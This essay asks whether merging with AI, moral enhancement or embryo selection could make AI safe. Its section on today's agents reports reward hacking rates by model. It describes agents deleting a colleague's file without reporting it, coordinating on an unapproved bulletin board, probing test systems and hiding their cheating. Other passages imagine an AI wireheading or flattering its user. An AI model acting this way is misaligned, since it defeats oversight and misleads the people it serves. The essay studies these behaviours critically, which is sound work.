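The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar connects survival with values more closely. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and later work, he accepts moderate enhancement but rejects changes that take people far beyond human abilities. Much of what people value suits beings with roughly human abilities. A marathon is worth running because it is hard for a human body, and a mind that saw the best move at once would find little pleasure in chess. He thinks radically enhanced people could lose touch with their earlier lives because what once filled them would no longer interest them. They might become dangerous if they also lost interest in people who had not been enhanced.

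### Could technology improve people's motives?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people more intelligent without making them kinder could be disastrous. It is easier to kill many people than to save them, and scientific progress gives more people the means to kill on that scale. If ten million people could start a deadly epidemic and only one in a million wanted to, there would still be ten people to stop. Human sympathy evolved in small groups and does not extend easily to strangers. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted research into biological methods of moral enhancement, and thought that a safe and effective one should perhaps be compulsory.

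The philosopher John Harris objected to moral enhancement on the grounds that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, and that reasoning and education are better ways to improve behaviour. Persson and Savulescu replied that people who are kind by nature are no less free than others. This seems right, but the reply is strongest when people choose the treatment, and those who most need it would be the least likely to choose it.

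Nobody has a treatment that clearly makes people more moral. In a 2005 experiment, the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting with money, but most attempts to replicate the effect failed. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, which is close to the fault that Persson and Savulescu hoped to correct. Molly Crockett and colleagues found that an antidepressant made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, which is a moral improvement according to some moral theories but not others. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a study in which therapy seemed to make psychopathic offenders more dangerous by improving the social skills they used to manipulate people, though other researchers are more hopeful about treatment.

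Moral enhancement would be more practical for a small group of candidates for great power than for a whole population. But someone would still have to decide which motives to strengthen, and by how much. Too much sympathy might make such a person easy to deceive, and too much loyalty might lead them to obey a bad government. Enhancement was supposed to avoid the problem of deciding what a very powerful mind should care about, which was the hard part of Friendly AI.

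### When is a change in values a loss?

Hanson thinks people are too quick to treat different values as a disaster. Every generation has differed from the one before, and few people today would want their great-great-grandparents' values back. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes for readers of Bostrom's book, includes his comparison of people who dislike the idea of a world of ems to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. In 1994 he asked what would happen if our children took over and refused to pay for our pensions. Children mostly don't refuse, and he thought this was because the generations live and work together. He wanted uploads to have a full place in ordinary society for the same reason.

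Value change among uploads would only partly resemble value change between human generations. Children grow up among older people, depend on them for years and argue with them constantly, so each generation has time to persuade the other. An upload population could change its values in months without any persuasion, because some members made more copies of themselves than others.

One reasonable test of whether a change in someone's values came from learning something, rather than merely being altered, is whether they could explain it to their earlier self. Someone who loses a prejudice after getting to know the people it was about can say what they learned, but someone who stopped caring about strangers when they installed a new module can only report that strangers no longer matter to them. The test is imperfect because the earlier self may be stubborn, and a very intelligent later self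 may be able to justify anything.

Hanson's own priorities show how much can depend on this. Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016) reports how he rated possible futures from 0 to 10 when Caplan asked him to. He gives a 2 to a future in which humans carry on without any AI until they die out naturally. He gives a 5 to one that reaches the age of ems, because civilisation then has a decent chance of continuing. If biological humans go extinct a year later, his score falls only to 4.9. Caplan wrote that he had expected and feared this answer. Hanson may be right that the ems would have lives worth living, but the future he rates at 4.9 would completely fail to protect the people alive now.

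Enhanced humans would need to keep only some of their values to protect everyone else. A person who stopped caring about poetry, marriage and even their own death could still keep a promise to defend others. Keeping all human values would not guarantee protection, because someone whose values had not changed could use their new abilities only for their own family.

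## Would merging remove the need to make AI safe?

Even if a person could merge with an AI and keep all their own values, the machine half would still have goals of some kind, and those might be bad. Anyone who offers merging as an alternative to Friendly AI therefore has to explain what would keep the machine half safe.

### Tool or agent

One answer is that the machine would only carry out commands. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described such a partnership in his 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis". People would set the goals and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. If a computer had done all of that instantly, then by Amdahl's law he would have worked 1/0.15, or about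 6.7, times as fast, which is still far too slow to compete with a superintelligence.

To add much more, the machine has to plan and make judgements, such as which approach to try, what to leave out and when the job is finished. Its goals then matter as much as those of any other capable AI. Joining it to someone's brain does not remove the need to make those goals safe, which is the problem that Yudkowsky's programme set out to solve.

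In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a middle ground in which people build very capable AI as a tool that plans but does not act, much as Google Maps works out a route and leaves the driving to a person. Yudkowsky replied that this works only while people can check the plans. Anyone can check a route on a map, but people could not easily check a plan with a million steps, and the software would have to choose which of its consequences to mention. To choose well, it would need to know what people care about.

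A rough calculation suggests that a merged person would have to leave many decisions to the machine. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, someone can give 288,000 bits of guidance in an eight-hour day, or about 48,000 words. That is plenty for one assistant, but only 48 words each for a thousand AI agents. The person could send all thousand the same long instruction, but it would be less specific to each agent's task, and each agent would have to fill the gaps from its own training. The person would therefore have to trust the machine's goals more as the merger added to their abilities.

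### The case for an anchor

Supporters of merging can reply that the connection itself would make the machine's goals safe. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the EA Forum, suggests that if AI were part of us, its motives would be "intrinsically tied to ours" more strongly than if engineers had programmed them in. Strad acknowledges that the post is speculative.

Musk's comparison with the brain makes the idea more plausible. The cortex, which does most of our planning, is much more intelligent than the older parts of the brain behind hunger, fear and affection, yet it works hard to satisfy them. Musk thinks AI could become a third layer that serves the other two. Hardly anyone wants to lose either their intellect or their feelings, so a more intelligent part need not turn against a less intelligent one. Nobody would have to write down human values either, because an AI that could sense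 what its user wanted would not need a definition.

But the cortex and the older parts of the brain have ties that favour cooperation. They grow from the same genes and die with the same body, and the older parts help determine what the cortex learns, through chemicals such as dopamine. An AI model trained in a data centre has none of these ties unless engineers supply them. Even in the brain, they constrain behaviour only loosely. People invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which satisfy old drives without the results that made those drives useful to our ancestors.

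An AI that could read its user's thoughts would also have to decide which of them to act on. The Conversation compares this to a robot soldier having to recognise and refuse an unlawful order. A man who is furious with a colleague for ten seconds does not want his AI to act on that anger. To ignore it, the AI needs some idea of what he would want after calming down, and giving AI that understanding is a large part of alignment.

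### Training on brain signals

Engineers could try to build the missing ties in several ways, and the simplest is to use brain activity in training. Developers already train AI models on human reactions. They pay people to compare answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then adjust the AI until it scores well. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes recording the raters' brains at the same time. In simplified form, the AI would learn to maximise

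score = r + αB − βD

where r is the predicted rating, B is a signal from brain areas that respond to value, and D measures how far the AI has moved from its earlier version. The weights α and β determine how much B and D count.

This could capture things a rating leaves out. If a rater's brain activity showed uncertainty, for example, developers could give that rating less weight. Donoso, who works for a Swiss neurotechnology company, offers a theory but no experiment. Donoso does mention recent work in which electrical signals from the scalp helped match AI-generated images to people's preferences.

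Like ordinary ratings, the method misses well-hidden mistakes, because a rater's brain reacts only to what the rater notices. Feelings are also a poor guide to value. Donoso suggests that training might penalise answers that provoke negative emotions, but a truthful warning that your business is about to fail would provoke them too. Since nobody can sit in a scanner for every answer, software would have to predict most of the brain signals, and an AI could then learn to exploit the software's errors.

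None of this requires anyone to merge with a machine. A few hundred volunteers wearing electrode caps could supply the data before a model's release, and its users would not need implants.

### Constant feedback

A brain link could also let a person correct an AI while it works. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic, involuntary electrical response within a fraction of a second. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting other objects. A decoder estimated the probability p that an observer had seen a mistake, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p in addition to its task rewards.

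Late in training, the arm trained with brain signals succeeded in 39 percent of tests. An arm with a carefully hand-designed reward succeeded in 54 percent, and one that learned only from success and collisions succeeded in none. So brain signals can teach a machine something useful, even through a decoder that is right only 70 to 90 percent of the time. However, the signals were recorded from 12 people watching a real robot in an earlier study, not the simulated arm.

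*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which the success rate rose from 22 percent without brain signals to 37 percent with a moderate weight on them, then fell to 14 percent at the heaviest weight. The results varied so much between runs that some of this may be chance. Kim got the best results with the heaviest weight, so it is still unclear how much a machine should rely on such signals. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes adding a different signal, based on changes in blood oxygen that light sensors can detect through the skull.

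Noise matters more in supervision than in training, where thousands of examples average it out. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions while its user watches, 10 of them are mistakes, and the decoder is right 80 percent of the time. The decoder will catch 8 of the mistakes and raise 198 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 26 will be real.

The user also has to be watching. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. If the messages averaged 50 words, a person reading at normal speed would need about 233 hours to read them all, so the error signal from their brain would come several weeks late.

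### Shared reward

The AI and the person would be most closely tied if they shared the same reward, so that the AI did well only when activity in the person's reward system rose. For Musk's comparison with the cortex to hold, a merger would have to work roughly this way. But the easiest way to increase that activity may be to stimulate the reward system directly. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let them switch on the current by pressing a lever, and some rats pressed it thousands of times an hour. An AI with access to a person's reward system could stimulate it in a similar way, and the person might be too happy to object. The same failure could happen without an implant, as in MIRI's example of a superintelligence that keeps people happy in jars.

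Engineers could remove the AI's ability to stimulate the brain, but it could still flatter its user, hide bad news or recommend drugs. They could instead make the AI shut down if the person died. That would give it a reason to keep the person alive, but no reason to leave them free or to care about anyone else.

### How today's agents behave

All this matters more because many AI agents do not reliably do what their users intend. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, including one for "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In one scenario, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) and Faisal.

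| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself. Neuralink's demonstration with Kenneth Shock used a version of Grok, and the latest Grok model in the table is second from the bottom.

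These agents faced the same scenarios, so the nearly eightyfold difference between them must come mostly from how developers built and trained them. A brain link would change how an instruction reached the model, but not the model itself.

The agents may have cheated because they did not know that people minded. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested something close to this by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. Telling them firmly not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, and a link that conveyed people's wishes more fully might achieve something similar. But even with the user's wishes stated in plain English, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. Some switched from looking up answers online to probing the test system.

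British government tests support the same conclusion. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in one set of tests cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes another British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

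A brain link might help more with the failures that users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. Software classified 43 percent of them as overeagerness and only 6 percent as reward hacking. An agent that could detect its user's alarm might stop before it removed the wrong folder, but whether it stops when its user objects would again depend on its training.

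### Everyone outside the merger

Even if merging tied an AI perfectly to a person, it would make only that AI safe. Developers would still build AIs that aren't merged with people, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) without surgery. Faisal reports that the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs.

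Most people would also remain unmerged, at least for a long time. Surgeons had fitted about a million cochlear implants by 2022, nearly forty years after American regulators first approved one, even though the implants work well and treat a common disability. If implants for healthy people spread ten times as fast, they would reach ten million people in forty years, or roughly one person in 800. Everyone else would need those who had merged to protect them, or at least to leave them alone.

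Some people would not want an implant even if it were free, and they might find it hard to refuse. Erler and Müller think the pressure to accept one would be greatest in the armed forces, where people have to follow orders. They also describe a headband, tried in some Chinese schools, that reports pupils' attention levels to their teachers. It needs no surgery and may not measure attention accurately, but a child whose teacher hands one out has little choice about wearing it.

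Merged people would not necessarily agree with one another either. An AI tied closely to one person's wants would serve that person even if they wanted to harm others. According to Erler and Müller, the American and Chinese armed forces have both reportedly considered using brain interfaces to speed up decisions. If officers on each side merged with AIs that shared their loyalties, each AI would stay aligned with its officer as intended, but the two sides would still fight, and the war would move faster.

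### Who runs the device?

Musk's hope of spreading the power of AI matches what he and OpenAI's other founders wrote in 2015, that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". Ten million merged people would be harder for one tyrant to coerce than ten million people without AI, provided each controlled their own machine part.

Merging would probably not remove the need to make AI safe. A chip inside the skull can give off only a small fraction of a watt without overheating the brain, while a single processor of the kind that runs leading AI models can draw 700 watts. The powerful part of the merged system would therefore have to run in a data centre, whose operator could inspect it, change it or switch it off. Elon Musk's companies make both the Neuralink implant and the AI model Grok.

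Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to steer users towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners. A person who reads such advice on a screen can wonder who profits from it. If the advice arrived as a feeling, like the hypothetical airport guard's sense of recognition, the person might not think to question it, and one software update could shift the hunches of millions of people at once.

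Smartphones suggest that merging could both spread ability and concentrate control. Billions of people have a smartphone, and nearly all these phones run software from Apple or Google. Governments could require implant makers to let users choose their AI, or run one on their own computers. That would help, but users can run only open-weight models themselves, and these cheat much more often than the best closed models, according to Gray Swan's figures.

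### Security and mental privacy

An outsider might also take control of an implant. In 2017 the medical company Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers for a software update because a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed them. Nobody is known to have been harmed. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new connected medical devices to show regulators how they will find and fix such flaws. Erler and Müller point out that brain interfaces also raise a problem of blame, because an implant may carry out a harmful command that came from the user's brain but was a stray thought the user could not control.

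Brain implants can already read some stray thoughts. In 2025 a Stanford team showed that speech implants could pick up some words participants only thought, including numbers they were silently counting. The team also built a safeguard that ignored inner speech until the participant imagined a password.

Several laws now protect brain data. Colorado has treated it as sensitive personal information since August 2024 and California since January 2025, and Montana and Connecticut have also added protections. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent first, but its law covers only data that companies use to identify people. California mainly lets people limit what companies do with their data afterwards. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's recordings.

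Privacy laws of this kind deal mostly with taking information out of the brain. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the danger of machines influencing the brain. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses techniques beyond a person's awareness to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its explanatory text mentions brain interfaces as a possible means. A regulator would still have to prove that a particular thought came from the machine.

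### What would have to come first

An AI that is safe enough to use on a screen may not be safe enough to join to a brain. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can close the window, ask a friend or wait before deciding, and all of these become harder when the AI takes part in the person's thinking. Merging therefore requires better alignment than ordinary use does. An AI aligned well enough to merge with would also be safe to use on a screen, so people who had built one would already have most of the protection that merging was supposed to provide.

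Merging could be safe without alignment only if the machine half stayed a simple tool, but a simple tool would give the person too little ability to stand up to AIs that plan for themselves. A more capable machine half would have to be aligned.

A brain-computer interface could still be a useful addition to AI safety work. Developers might use brain signals to find where people's ratings are uncertain, and a fast way to object would help anyone who supervises an agent, especially someone who cannot speak or move. A signal that stopped an agent half a second after its user noticed a mistake would be valuable, provided developers had first built the agent to obey it.

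## Could more intelligent people help make AI safe without keeping pace with it?

Most of the trouble with merging comes from trying to match AI. Enhanced researchers would have a smaller task if they only wanted to work out how to build a safe AI. Unlike the team of sped-up uploads, they would have biological brains and work at human speed. It would not matter if the machines they had made safe then far surpassed them.

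### Problems too hard for the people we have

The philosopher Philippe Verdoux made an early case for this in 2010, writing about existential risks, which threaten human extinction. Verdoux thought humans might fail to understand a risk for two reasons. It might have more interacting parts than anyone can keep in mind, or it might require concepts that human brains cannot form, much as a dog cannot form the concept of an interest rate. Adding researchers helps with the first kind of problem, because they can divide it up, but not with the second if none of them can form the necessary concepts. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Verdoux's hope that enhancement could turn "previously incomprehensible mysteries into tractable problems".

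Nobody knows whether AI safety is a mystery of that sort, and people are bad at recognising one. In 1835 Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn what the stars are made of. Within thirty years scientists were working it out from starlight, which took a new instrument but no increase in human intelligence.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepted that human enhancement would speed up work on both building AI and controlling it, and asked which would gain more. McAleese (2022) follows his reasoning in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. Developers can build AI by trial and error, but a method for controlling a superintelligence may have to work the first time, so it depends more on foresight and abstract thought. More intelligent people might also see the danger sooner. If so, that is a reason to want superintelligence later, when more capable people would be in charge of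 it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments from a German university seminar, lists this consideration alongside the opposing one that enhancement is itself a path to superintelligence.

A simple inequality shows how much better enhancement would have to be for safety than for AI. Suppose that, at present speeds, the remaining safety work would take S years and dangerous AI is A years away. Enhancement makes safety work s times faster and AI work a times faster. Safety is ready first if S/s < A/a, or

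s/a > S/A

If enhancement speeds up safety research and AI research equally, it does not change which finishes first. McAleese guessed in 2022 that the safety problem might take about 50 years to solve. If dangerous AI were 20 years away, enhancement would have to speed up safety research two and a half times as much as AI research. If it were five years away, the ratio would have to be ten, and Bostrom's point about foresight seems too weak to support a ratio that large.

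Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to AI research alongside human enhancement. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that smarter humans might help humanity find a way out. If the halt held, safety researchers would not have to keep pace with advancing AI, so even a modest improvement in their work would help.

In an *FAQ* from 2026, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now promotes human intelligence amplification, asks supporters of a pause, "We pause, and then what?" He argues that the pause is wasted if nobody is making progress on a lasting solution, and he proposes creating people able to find one. They might solve alignment, or work out how to enforce a stronger ban or improve how societies make decisions.

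A little evidence supports the hope that more intelligent people would make better decisions. Eugenio Proto and colleagues had volunteers play a repeated game in which cheating earns more at first but cooperation earns more over time, and groups with higher intelligence scores learned to cooperate more. But a treaty on AI is very different from a laboratory game between two students, because it involves governments that can't see each other's moves and may not want the same thing.

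### Pills and electric currents

Drugs would be the quickest way to enhance working researchers. In 2020 Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil by 0.12. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, those effects would equal about three and two points, respectively, for as long as the drug lasted. Amphetamine had no clear effect. In a 2023 experiment, 40 volunteers on such drugs worked harder at a difficult packing puzzle but chose worse moves.

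Supplements look no better. *SRG 4* records that in 2014 the independent researcher Gwern Branwen would not have been surprised if creatine gave ordinary people three extra IQ points. A later trial with 123 participants estimated a gain of 1 to 2.5 points, which is small enough to be chance.

Electrical stimulation through the scalp has a similar record. In 2016, Mancuso and colleagues combined the results of 31 articles and found that stimulation paired with memory training slightly improved working memory. The benefit from stimulation alone was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for publication bias.

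In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen dismisses most of this as "weaksauce". He argues that a stimulant or a good night's sleep may help people reach their best more often without raising their best. He also cites "Algernon's law", named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story, which holds that if a simple change to the brain made people more intelligent without a downside, it would probably have evolved already. There are exceptions, since evolution limited the brain's energy use and a modern person can just eat more. The law is still a good reason to doubt that a pill will raise intelligence much.

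### The best of ten embryos

Genetic selection is different because it uses variation that already exists. A couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos, and someone has to choose which to implant. A laboratory can read DNA from a few cells of each embryo and add up thousands of small effects that studies of large populations have linked to IQ. Geneticists call the total a polygenic score. If the parents pick the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over picking at random is roughly

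gain ≈ i(n) × 15 × r / √2

Here i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The √2 is there because embryos from the same parents have only about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people.

For ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. If the score accounts for a tenth of the variance in IQ (r² = 0.1), then r is 0.316 and the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.316 / 1.414, or about 5 points.

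| Embryos | r² = 0.1 | r² = 0.2 | r² = 0.33 | r² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 11.4 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 18.8 |

With today's scores, going from ten embryos to twenty adds only about one IQ point, so more accurate scores matter more than extra embryos. Many couples never get ten usable embryos, and some of those they have will fail to implant. A score may also predict less well between siblings than between strangers, because it partly reflects the advantage of growing up in a certain kind of family, which siblings share.

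Published estimates of the gain differ mostly because they assume different values of r. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, assuming a score that accounts for half of the variance in IQ. No such score existed then or exists now. They were estimating what selection could do once geneticists knew enough, and even so they expected its effects over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern calculated an upper limit of 9 points, assuming that common DNA variants account for 33 percent of the variance.

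Ehud Karavani and colleagues were much less hopeful in 2019. With the scores then available, they expected a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos, which implies an r² of little more than 0.02. They also tested a height score, a much better predictor, in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the sibling average in five.

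Scores have improved since. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reported in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025) that the company Herasight had begun offering an IQ predictor that could add 6 to 9 points through embryo selection. A commenter at Aporia Magazine interpreted Herasight's online tool as showing a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos. By the formula, a gain of 7 points requires an r² of 0.18, which is plausible, while 9 requires 0.30, close to Gwern's limit. Herasight has accused a rival, Nucleus, of publishing misleading and unreliable predictions.

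The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of these companies, gets a similar number. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. Gusev considers this very little, because a person's score differs by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later. That is a good reason for a couple not to expect much, but it is a weaker argument about populations, because random testing errors cancel out across many people and leave a gain in the average intact. All these figures are predictions, since the children chosen as embryos for their predicted IQ are still far too young to show whether the choice worked.

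If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple. But only about one American baby in forty is conceived through IVF, and a 5-point gain for all of those babies would raise the share above 145 by only about 5 percent. *SRG 4* cites research in which ability predicted later careers even among the top 1 percent in mathematics, so more people at that level would probably mean somewhat more good research, but it would not produce the kind of minds Verdoux envisioned.

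### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom thought a second technology could make the effects very large. In *iterated embryo selection*, which Shulman first described in its present form in 2009, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. Repeating the process would fit many generations of selection into a few years, with nobody born until the end. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by at most about 65 points.

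Researchers have produced healthy mice from eggs they grew from stem cells, but nobody has done this in humans. The reference entry *Iterated embryo selection* calls this the main technical obstacle and cites forecasters who expect the first human birth from such an egg in the 2030s.

Benson-Tilsen wants "many people" with intelligence seven standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of about 205. On a normal curve, fewer than one person among everyone who has ever lived would score that high. He divides the work into knowing which genome to aim for, making a cell that contains it, and giving that cell the right epigenetic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. A cell grown in a dish has the wrong marks, and an embryo made from it would not develop normally. He considers the first task solved well enough and the second probably not very hard. The third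 is unsolved, and he calls it the main bottleneck.

Benson-Tilsen's estimate of the gain starts from a score that accounts for at least a ninth of the variance in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is about a third. If a laboratory could raise that score by ten standard deviations, IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This gain is enormous but well short of his target. Unless their parents were already exceptional, only about one in 20,000 of these children would reach seven standard deviations above the mean, assuming other influences on IQ varied as they do now. He wants the technology used on a large scale, partly because wisdom and originality are harder to select for and would have to turn up by chance.

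The calculation also assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond anything seen in a living person. They might, judging from farm animals, but such extreme changes may also do harm. Commercial chickens in 2005 grew to more than four times the weight of a 1957 breed on the same feed, but fast-growing breeds are prone to leg and heart trouble.

| Method | What exists | What is missing | Suggested gain |
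|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one embryo | A commercial service | Better scores, and results from grown children | About 5 to 9 points from ten embryos |
| Iterated selection | Mice born from laboratory-grown eggs | Human eggs and sperm from stem cells | Up to 65 points in five rounds |
| Embryo editing | Three children with edits aimed at one gene | Safe editing at a great many places | Perhaps 50 points |
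| Editing adult brains | Gene editing in patients' blood and liver cells | A way to reach enough brain cells safely | 30 to 45 points at the very most |

Editing adults' genes would avoid waiting for children to grow up. However, many of the relevant genes act in childhood, the editing tools can damage DNA, and many brain cells would never receive the edit. Benson-Tilsen therefore calls a gain of two or three standard deviations an optimistic ceiling. He also considers implanting laboratory-grown neurons and linking distant parts of a brain through electrodes. He thinks such a link would need more than a million connections to make a major difference, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand and kill neurons when inserted.

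He expects adult methods to take decades too. Geneticists can learn from billions of people who already exist, but someone testing a new brain treatment must wait perhaps a year to learn how it affected one volunteer.

### What the law allows, and what people object to

American law does not stop parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted IQ. Britain allows embryo testing only for serious conditions on an official list, although *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some patients were obtaining their embryos' raw data and sending it to an American company. Germany also limits testing to serious disease and the risk of stillbirth. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, notes that professional societies have warned that genetic scores for embryos are not ready for clinical use.

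The rules on editing embryos are much stricter. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. When Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020, they found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly permitted it. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has stopped the drug regulator from considering applications for trials. Investors including Sam Altman have nevertheless backed Preventive, a company formed to study embryo editing as a way to prevent disease.

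Benson-Tilsen takes most seriously the moral objection that the child cannot consent. No child consents to its genes or upbringing, and he adds that parents could also select for health and sanity. But these children would be expected to do a particular job. A girl whose parents chose her genome so that she could save the world from AI might prefer to be a cellist, and a decent society would have to let her. Because some of the children would choose other work, the plan needs many more children than researchers.

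Others fear a return to eugenics. The usual reply is that the eugenicists of the last century relied on state coercion, including forced sterilisation, while parents today choose for themselves. That difference is important, although parents may feel pressure to select embryos if everyone else does. Cost makes this worse, because Herasight has charged as much as $50,000. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* also points out that the scores work best for populations like those in the original studies, where most participants had European ancestry. Public money could make screening affordable fairly quickly, but collecting good data on people of other ancestries would take much longer.

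Selecting embryos for intelligence may carry hidden medical risks, because some genetic variants linked to more education also seem to make bipolar disorder more likely. Clinics could screen for that too, but every extra requirement leaves fewer embryos to choose from and lowers the gain in IQ.

Attitudes toward testing embryos for intelligence could change. The surveys cited in *Iterated embryo selection* found that between 13 and 28 percent of people approved of it. Shulman and Bostrom observed that IVF was about as unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, when approval rose sharply.

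### Waiting for them to grow up

Benson-Tilsen puts the built-in delay at 15 to 20 years and accepts that his preferred method is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15. He doubts that it will, because he thinks AI models got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out and are still poor at forming new concepts. That explanation is harder to defend now that AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had no human proof to copy.

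He illustrates the odds with a constant yearly chance h that AGI arrives. The chance that it has still not arrived after t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ

Suppose the strong genetic methods take ten years to develop and the children another twenty to grow up, so t = 30. If h is 5 percent, the children have a 21 percent chance of reaching adulthood before AGI arrives. At 10 percent a year, which he calls extremely aggressive, the chance is 4 percent. At 20 percent a year, which would make AGI more likely than not within about three years, it is close to one in a thousand.

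Benson-Tilsen replies that reducing extinction risk by a few percentage points is worth a great deal, and that hardly anyone works on this. He may be right that the money would be well spent. But if these numbers are right, the plan will probably fail unless governments slow AI down.

The slowdown would have to last about forty years if developing the methods takes ten years, growing up takes twenty and solving the problem takes another ten. Choosing among embryos with today's genetic scores would save the first ten years, but would produce researchers only slightly more able than the ones we have. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Many people in the industry would consider that extreme, yet a child born in 2027 would be only 13 when the delay ended.

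A ban would also become harder to enforce as computer chips improved, because each year a smaller group could afford to break it.

Ordinary researchers would have those forty years as well. McAleese supposed that each year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point, starting from 50 percent in 2022. On that assumption, forty years would lower it to 10 percent even if nobody were enhanced. The figures are guesses, but if safety research mostly needs time, a long pause is enough and enhancement is unnecessary. Benson-Tilsen thinks it needs ability that nobody alive has, in which case ordinary researchers would make some progress and then get stuck.

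### Would cleverer people build dangerous AI sooner?

Benson-Tilsen takes up this question in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) and a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects reasons why enhancement might increase the danger. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) had already weighed one of them against a possible benefit. Iterated selection might make humanity wiser and more likely to get Friendly AI right, but a large new supply of clever people could speed up AGI more than Friendly AI. Thousands of people can work on different parts of AGI at once, while Friendly AI may depend more on long chains of thought that are hard to divide. MIRI did not know which effect would be larger.

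Bostrom hoped that intelligent people would see the danger, but seeing it has not been enough. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They evidently understood the argument but kept building AI, each with reasons for thinking it better to be at the front. Extra intelligence would not have changed those incentives. Adding moral enhancement might, but no one knows how to do it.

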